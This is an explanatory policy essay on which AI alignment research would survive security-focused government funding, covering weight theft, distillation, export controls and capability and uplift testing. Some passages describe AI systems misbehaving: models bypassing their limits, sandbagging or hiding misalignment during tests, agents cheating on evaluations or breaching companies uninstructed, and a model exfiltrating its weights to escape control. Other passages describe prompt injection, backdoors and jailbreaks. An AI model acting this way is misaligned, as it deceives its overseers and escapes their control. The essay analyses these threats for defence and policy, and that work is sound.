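# Which AI Alignment Research Survives When Governments Fund Only Security Against Adversaries

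## What counts as security against adversaries, and how to test a research agenda against it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. It is part of AI safety, which also includes testing what dangerous things a system can do and finding ways to limit the damage when it goes wrong. Companies, universities and nonprofits do most of this work, but in late 2023 the British and US governments each announced an AI Safety Institute.

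Both names have since changed. UK technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new British name better reflected a focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes aligning systems with human values, to AI security, which means protecting AI from outside threats.

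Alignment researchers who want public money do some work that plainly helps against spies and criminals. It is much less obvious why a security budget should pay for work that would matter just as much in a world without spies.

### The policy changes of 2025 and 2026

- 14 February 2025: Kyle announces that the UK AI Safety Institute will become the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST, the US standards agency.
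- 23 July 2025: The White House releases America's AI Action Plan.
- 2 June 2026: President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on AI and cyber defence.
- 5 June 2026: Trump issues a memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".
- By 12 October 2026: CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
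- 16 October 2026: CAISSI and two security agencies publish guidance on AI agents that act without instructions.

The name changes are weak evidence of a change in mission. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* treats the first American renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The second is probably even weaker evidence, because it came within two weeks of an order about vocabulary. That order made "SI" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human level at any mental work, but US documents from the autumn of 2026 do not use the term in that sense.

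The motives behind the June 2026 directives were also mixed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, traced them partly to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws could help hackers. Klare also cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and evidence that advanced models had bypassed limits set by their programmers. Hackers are adversaries, but a model that bypasses its limits without anyone prompting it to is a different kind of problem.

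### Misuse, attack and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. It can happen even when the system works perfectly. For example, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model to carry out a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recounts the case.

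In an attack on a system, the AI is the target. In one example of prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) reads the page, obeys the instruction and sends its user's files to a stranger. Other attacks target the model itself. The slides of In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) list backdoors, where an attacker plants behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, along with poisoned training data and model extraction. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, distinguishes these intentional incidents from unintentional ones such as user error and unauthorised decisions by the system.

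Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operator's intentions when nobody has instructed it to. For example, an agent with access to a company's accounts might make payments that no one authorised.

The payments could look identical on a bank statement whether or not an outsider had hijacked the agent. The American guidance of October 2026 distinguishes such cases by who, if anyone, ordered the action. CAISSI wrote this guidance with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action.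 If a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor produced the action, it counts as instructed, and the agencies do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

They also distinguish control incidents, which the AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. But an agent that moves a machine in a way nobody authorised may cause a control incident without any cyberattack.

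Definitions of loss of control vary in how much they require. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, reserve the term for situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The American agencies require less, since a control incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The distinction between malice and malfunction varies less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey backed by 29 governments, lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

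### The research agendas

Weight security is the agenda closest to conventional security work. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Researchers therefore look for ways to keep thieves and disloyal staff from getting them.

Evaluation covers two different activities. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a harmful field such as hacking or biological weapons. Often the useful measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do without being asked, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging their work. Both are harder when a model can detect that it is being tested. Casper and Mindermann warn that the model may then show less harmful ability than it has, which researchers call sandbagging, or conceal its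 misalignment.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings, not just its answers. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to make it fail, for example with a prompt injection.

The remaining agendas concern the system's own conduct more directly. AI control means measures that keep a system within bounds even if it is not aligned, such as restricted access, monitoring by people or other models, and a reliable way to shut it down. Training for good values tries to make such measures less necessary by shaping the model's aims. Theory is the agenda furthest from any product. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to study questions such as when a learning system would keep its goals as it became more capable, or let people correct them.

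Much of this research overlaps in practice. An interpretability tool can serve as a monitor, and a propensity evaluation can show whether training for good values worked. The divisions are still useful because funders tend to support one kind of research and not the next.

### The adversary test

A research agenda passes the test if a funder who cares only about security against hostile people and states would pay for it in the form its researchers want. It passes in part if that funder would pay only for a narrower version, and it fails if the funder wouldn't pay for any version.

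An agenda partially passes if the funder would support its researchers and some of their methods, but not their original question. Suppose a team wants to learn why models deceive people. The funder has no interest in that, but would pay the same team to check whether a foreign model contains a planted trigger. Counting this as a full pass would be misleading, even if the grant still has "interpretability" in the title.

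An adversary here is a person, group or state that wants to cause harm by stealing, misusing, attacking or sabotaging an AI system. This includes criminals and disloyal employees as well as foreign governments, but not the AI system itself. Excluding the AI system is the most debatable part of the test, because a deceptive model resembles a disloyal employee in many ways and calls for similar defences, such as limiting access, keeping logs and trusting nobody too far. But if the model could count as the adversary, nearly all alignment research would be security research by definition, and the test would hardly distinguish one agenda from another. NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish the agent from any "adversarial source" in their definition of a control incident.

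Here, "would pay" means that a funder with a limited budget would choose the proposal over other ways of buying the same protection. A slight security benefit isn't enough, because almost any knowledge about AI helps a defender a little, and a researcher can link almost any project to China. If a better lock on the server room gives more protection for less money, the funder wouldn't pay for a theory paper with only a slight security benefit.

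Casper and Mindermann group their research priorities under seven policy areas, which illustrate how this test works. Cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and image-based abuse all involve someone who means harm. So, for the most part, does the safety of open-weight models, since anyone can download and retrain them. Mental health and consumer protection does not, since the worry there is a chatbot that reinforces a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs, and neither does loss of control. AI agents in the economy fall on both sides, because a business wants its agents to resist hijacking and also to be reliable when nobody is attacking.

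These verdicts don't measure how valuable the research is. Someone who thinks loss of control is the largest danger from AI could accept all of them and still conclude that the funder has the wrong priorities.

### Assurance, a second reason to pay

Assurance is evidence that a system will do what its operator needs, and it is useful even without an adversary. An officer's planning software can send fuel to the wrong base without any enemy tampering, which gives the officer's government a reason to pay for research that would prevent such errors.

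Trump gave this reason official standing in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes assurance one of four pillars of policy, and requires the military and intelligence agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and the definition doesn't mention an adversary. The same pillar also requires agencies to ensure that neither an adversary nor a commercial supplier can disable a system that soldiers depend on. A single paragraph of policy can therefore cover both reliability and security against adversaries, and it takes some care to see which one supports a given piece of research.

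An adversary here is someone who wants to steal, misuse, attack or sabotage an AI system. The existence of a rival army is not enough. One could object that security can't be separated from reliability, since armies need reliable equipment because they have enemies, and a funder who cares only about enemies might also pay for reliability. But without this limit on who counts as an adversary, anything that strengthens a military, such as better boots, would count as AI security.

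In Britain, by contrast, Kyle's letter described assurance as work on adopting AI safely across the economy, and placed it elsewhere in the department, outside the renamed institute. He ended the letter by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors, and that the country could not ignore them. That warning gives a government a reason to fund research against loss of control that depends on neither assurance nor defence against adversaries. An agenda funded for that reason survives without passing the adversary test.

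### What counts as evidence that an agenda has survived

The test depends on what an imaginary funder would do, and sensible people could disagree about that, so each verdict needs to be checked against what real governments have done. Five kinds of evidence are relevant: money, staff, published output, use by an agency, and a mandate that names the work.

A mandate is the easiest evidence to find, but it can be broader or narrower than the actual work. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page commits the centre to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems. It doesn't list loss of control, but the centre co-wrote the October guidance on that subject, so its published work went beyond its mandate.

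A mention in a plan is weaker than a mandate. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in the AI Action Plan. One of them delighted many safety researchers, and ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places a call for major investment in interpretability, control and robustness at the heart of the document. But the goals are nonbinding, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte noted in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), and adding another would have committed no money. A budget line is stronger evidence because it uses money that could have gone elsewhere, and a US agency may not spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Somebody has to prefer interpretability to another use of the same dollars before it gets into a budget.

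Presidential directives sit between the two. They bind agencies but provide no money. The order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027, and that the order relied on existing appropriations. For research on detecting vulnerabilities, Trump asked the budget office to determine whether any existing grant programme had suitable money available, and there may be none. These funding limits apply even to cyber defence, which is about the safest cause under a security mandate. NSPM-11, which orders agencies to prioritise research on reliability and steerability, is also subject to the availability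 of appropriations.

Staff and output are harder to fake, though they can be hard to interpret. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. That could mean the subject had become more important, or that the centre was losing its best people. Published work shows what staff have completed. NIST's list of the centre's work includes assessments of Chinese models and a draft on measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027. However, publications lag behind funding decisions, so a paper from 2026 may reflect a decision made in 2024.

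The best sign that research has found a customer is that an agency uses it. For example, the centre's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, provides for evaluation of AI systems at the point of purchase. Such a customer may keep paying after a minister or a slogan changes. But it wants answers to particular questions, and an evaluation that helps a buyer choose between two products doesn't necessarily advance anyone's understanding of why models misbehave.

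Secrecy distorts all five. NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex, and the June order calls for a classified process to test models' hacking abilities. Intelligence agencies may be funding alignment research that outsiders can't see. A missing budget line is therefore weaker evidence of no funding at the NSA than at NIST, which publishes most of its work.

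## Protecting model weights from theft

Weight security passes the adversary test more easily than any other agenda because the thief is an adversary by definition and the loss is easy to describe. A rival, a criminal group or a foreign army gets a copy of a model that a company spent heavily to train.

Someone who steals a model's weights also has a financial advantage, because they pay to run the model but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

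### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most later work on the subject uses that report's vocabulary. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. Its researchers used these interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as exploiting stolen passwords or outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with a supplier's code and carrying out an armed break-in. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

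A strong defence against one route does little to block the others. For example, a guard at the data centre can't stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights. RAND judged that eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for criminals and disgruntled staff but feasible for capable states, so a company that plans only for ordinary hackers could miss all eight.

RAND then defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

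| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use |
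| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

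### How far the laboratories had got by 2026

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the framework from weights to the methods and know-how behind them, which can leak in a short conversation, and identified 44 attack routes. RAND observed that the lower-level measures match good industry practice that most leading developers "might already be implementing". This is a cautious guess and much weaker evidence than an audit.

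The top level, SL5, was clearly still some way off. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. The task force wants to give companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are meant to stop an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

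Their design puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connection. Enclaves run only approved and cryptographically signed code. Current chips don't fully support this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attack. New chip features take years to develop, so companies that want SL5 in 2029 have to negotiate with chipmakers long before then.

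Some of the missing protections require new research. The draft requires companies to screen all outside data for hidden attacks that could corrupt a model during training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can do this reliably against sophisticated attackers, and that it will take breakthroughs in adversarial robustness. A funder of weight security therefore has a reason to pay for some robustness research as well.

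Protecting the weights could also slow other safety research. Much interpretability research requires direct access to the weights, so under the draft it would happen inside an enclave, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. This would probably frustrate researchers who like to try a new idea every hour.

### A limit on outgoing data

One SL4 measure, using hardware at the edge of the enclave to limit how much data leaves each day, works against both a thief and a model that tries to escape. If a model's weights fill 1,000 GB and the limit is 10 GB a day, a thief inside needs 100 days to send them all out. Without the limit, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them out in about 13 minutes.

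The calculation is the same if the model is sending the file, perhaps to run a copy of itself on a computer its developers don't control. The limit is on the amount of data, so it works even if nobody knows who is sending the data or why. It also works when nobody has noticed the attempt, which is why Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the last line of defence when monitoring fails.

A thief might need fewer than 100 days to steal the weights. Storing each number less precisely might shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the time to 25 days. If ten buildings hold the same weights and each has its own 10 GB allowance, a thief with access to all of them needs only 10 days. A thief might also hide pieces of the file in ordinary-looking traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to make this kind of covert theft take days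 or years instead of minutes or hours.

A limit also gets in the way of legitimate use. Ten gigabytes holds roughly 1.7 billion words of plain English, or about three million 500-word answers. That may be plenty for a research team, but it is far too little for a product with hundreds of millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The dispute probably matters less for the most sensitive models if their developers keep them for internal research, since far fewer people would use them.

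Several other theft defences also make it harder for a model to escape. On an isolated network, the model has nowhere to send its weights. Strict rules on code keep it from running its own program inside the enclave, and requiring two people to approve any critical operation means that one stolen password isn't enough to carry it out. Background checks, guards and tamper-resistant chips do much less to prevent escape, because they stop people from reaching the machines and the model is already there.

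Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat, and say that the defences against it overlap substantially with those against hostile states. But their draft contains no measures specific to such a model, and the overlap is mostly in defences that prevent escape. A model that stays on its developers' servers and quietly sabotages their research sends out no unusual amount of data, and neither does an agent that uses its authorised access to make a payment nobody wanted. A funder who has never thought about loss of control would therefore pay for the part of AI control that keeps a model's weights in one place, but would have little reason to fund the rest.

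### What the US government offered

A company would struggle to meet some of SL5's requirements by itself. Thiergart and colleagues doubt, for example, that private background checks are good enough against a foreign intelligence service. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, addresses this problem. The White House gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence community and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships are meant to secure the most advanced American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks".

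Under these partnerships, agencies may share threat intelligence, including which groups are targeting a company, strengthen its data centres, and help vet its staff. They may also attack its systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses, and support joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". The memorandum requires agencies to develop partnerships but lets them choose what each one includes, and a company can decline.

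Like other presidential directives, the memorandum provides no money itself, so section 4(c) is good evidence of a mandate but little evidence of spending. The mandate also covers only security research. A project on confining models or detecting poisoned data would fit easily, but one on why models deceive their users would need support from elsewhere.

### Distillation as theft

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version. It becomes an attack when a company uses it to copy a rival's model without permission. RAND listed distillation among its 38 routes to theft in 2024, and it became a policy concern in its own right in 2026.

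Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, The Next Web reported. On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). His memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence about such campaigns with American companies. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

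The accusations became more specific in September, when a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and said developers everywhere use the technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

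Penalties came more slowly. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its main trade blacklist over distillation. The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* urged the government to go further and address the link between these attacks and access to advanced chips.

The limit on outgoing data would hardly slow these campaigns, because a distiller collects only answers that any customer can get. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced a 500-word answer, the answers would total about 48 GB, less than five days' allowance in the earlier example. Companies have to catch the fraudulent accounts or make their models' answers less useful for training. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from altering conversation history, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

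Work on distillation attacks clearly counts as security against adversaries, but it adds very little to alignment research. It is closer to fraud prevention, and methods for catching fake customers don't help a developer whose own model is misbehaving.

### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's most drastic action in 2026 to keep a model from foreign adversaries was a restriction on access, not a measure against theft. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic cut off every customer to comply, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive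 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in iTnews, says Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. By its account, someone had essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

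Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the directive's probable legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used that power for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but no earlier order had been as broad.

The controls lasted 18 days in full or in part. On 26 June, after an assessment of "diversion risks", the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and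 report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Better protection of the weights would not have settled the jailbreak dispute, which was about what a customer could get the model to do without stealing the weights. The order was also poorly targeted as a safety measure, because it applied to foreign employees and so would have kept any foreign alignment researcher at Anthropic from studying the company's most capable models.

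### The lawful holder and the published model

Weight security assumes that the right people already have the weights. A well-guarded model can still do harm because its owner wants it to or has failed to align it. Guarding the weights doesn't stop a company from releasing a model it hasn't tested properly, or a government from using one to spy on its own citizens. RAND's report left misuse through a model's legitimate interface out of scope.

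Guarding model weights is also pointless when anyone can download them, which is why RAND excluded published models. These models are a large part of the market, and weight security does not affect their use. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, adaptable and performed nearly as well as the best models.

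### Whose interest does weight security serve?

A sceptic could say that all this mainly preserves a national lead. American officials often describe the harm in those terms, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that distillation threatened "U.S. technological leadership". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preserving that lead. In July it called for tighter export controls to extend it (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Someone who thinks advanced AI is about equally dangerous in American and Chinese hands might see little safety benefit in keeping it in American hands.

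One reason to protect model weights, whichever country is ahead, is that a thief can undo most of the developer's other safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards are in the weights, and that a thief could strip them out and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, but whoever has the weights can train it to comply. Monitoring and account bans fail too, because they work only while the model runs on the developer's servers.

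This reply seems right for a model with dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has. It is weaker when open-weight models come close, since a criminal could download one instead of stealing a model. The claim that every other safeguard fails is also slightly overstated, because a hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is still harder to hack, even for someone with a stolen model.

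The national lead may also matter for safety. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could make racing between countries worse. A developer that expects theft to erase its lead overnight has little reason to delay a release for more testing. Secure weights would let it delay with less risk to its lead, though it would still have to choose to do so.

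## Testing models for dangerous capabilities: the US testing centre and the order of June 2026

A delay for more testing is useful only if the tests can find something. Security funders mainly want to know what a model would let a hostile person do, so dangerous-capability evaluation passes the adversary test almost as easily as weight security does. By late 2026 the US government had a small civilian centre and a classified programme for such tests, but it had told the public very little about how American models performed in either.

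### How a capability benchmark works

A capability benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, usually by computer. In a hacking benchmark, each task might be a flawed program on an isolated machine, with a secret code that the model can obtain only by exploiting the flaw. If the model outputs the right code, it has broken in, and nobody needs to judge its method. Evaluators give every model the same tools and limits on time or computing power, then compare the share of tasks each solves.

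To compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with others, the American centre used nine public benchmarks covering cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It combined these with an internal test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in a different programming language.

Suppose a model solves 140 of the 200 tasks on a test, scoring 70%. A defender is more interested in how it would do on similar tasks that aren't on the test. If the 200 are a fair sample of those, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. Executive Gov, describing a NIST publication on benchmark statistics, reported that two measures of accuracy may differ and need different calculations. NIST also promoted a family of statistical models that can estimate the uncertainty more precisely if evaluators set them up correctly.

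A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do, because a hacker who fails can try again. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. Developers frequently give the centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With full safeguards, the evaluators might mistake a refusal for a lack of skill and miss a capability that someone could unlock with a jailbreak.

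Scores can still be too high if the model saw the answers in its training data or cheated, perhaps by looking up a solution online instead of finding the flaw. The centre's research blog, hosted by NIST, has a post on AI agents cheating in evaluations. Scores can also be too low if the evaluators gave the model clumsy tools or the model held back on purpose. When the centre asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, it conceded in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

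### How an uplift study works

A benchmark tests the model alone, but most misuse also involves a person, and a high score doesn't show how much the model would help that person. A trained chemist may already know everything the model could provide, while a beginner may fail in the laboratory even with perfect instructions.

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people complete a task. Researchers recruit volunteers with similar backgrounds and split them at random into two groups. Both groups get the same task, time limit and ordinary tools such as a search engine, but only one group gets the model. Markers decide whether each attempt succeeded without knowing which group the person was in. The uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar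 skills, and then have to argue that the result carries over to the dangerous task.

Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed without the model, and 35 of another 100 succeed with it. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Chance could account for some of that, and the standard error of the difference gives an idea of how much:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.062

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, in each direction, so it runs from about 3 to 27 points. This study is fairly good evidence that the model helps, but poor evidence of how much. An uplift of 3 points might not worry a government, but one of 27 points would mean that the model more than doubles the number of people who succeed.

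With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −12 to 42 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the model made no difference. With 400 in each group, it would narrow to about 9 to 21. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many people, which is one reason uplift studies cost much more than benchmarks.

The measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use. If its members have last year's model, the new model's uplift might be close to zero, even though both groups do far better than people who have only a search engine. Yearly studies of this kind could each find little uplift while the total danger kept growing.

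Small uplifts can also matter. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 1.75% has an uplift of less than one percentage point, but if 10,000 people made the attempt, 75 more would succeed. That would be a catastrophe if they were making biological weapons, though it might be tolerable if they were committing credit card fraud.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the testing centre's draft publication on the subject, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. A security funder can use this work because uplift is close to a direct measure of what an adversary gains from a model. But the presidential order of June 2026 offers the government no more than 30 days with a new model, and benchmarks fit that schedule much better than large studies, which take time to recruit for and run.

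### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for using it. The order describes the benchmark as a process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and provides for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

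Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The two sides can then choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early. This is meant to let a hospital or a water company find and fix flaws in its software before hackers have the same tool.

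Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", which could be weeks or months before public release. Some news reports instead described the 30 days as coming before public release.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would not meet the definition. Biology and chemistry remain in the civilian centre's mandate, but the order gives the centre's parent department, Commerce, only a consultative role. The benchmark also does not measure whether a model would hack anyone without instructions. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that the White House completed the framework weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. A test of hacking skill might have shown that those agents were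 capable of the breaches, without predicting that they would carry them out.

Trump also specified that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This leaves intact any power the government has under other laws, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those laws to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

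An earlier draft went further, proposing a mandatory 90-day review and formal authority for the government to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Trump rejected it on 21 May, worried that it could weaken America's lead. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the review period fell from 90 days to 30.

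It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it voluntary in form but stressed the institutional machinery behind it. The Brennan Center pointed out that a developer could apparently release a model after the 30 days even if the government still had concerns, but might face legal and financial retaliation. Most developers would already be aware of that risk after the Anthropic episode.

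The Brennan Center also doubted that the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI. The NSA had largely escaped deep cuts, though the administration had purged its leadership the year before. This may partly explain why the NSA became so prominent in the programme.

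The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but refused to disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, although the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public.

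### The civilian centre and its mandate

NIST's centre was already doing security work before Trump returned to office. In November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it set up a taskforce called TRAINS with the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. One stated purpose was to keep adversaries from misusing American technology. The taskforce continued under the new administration and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

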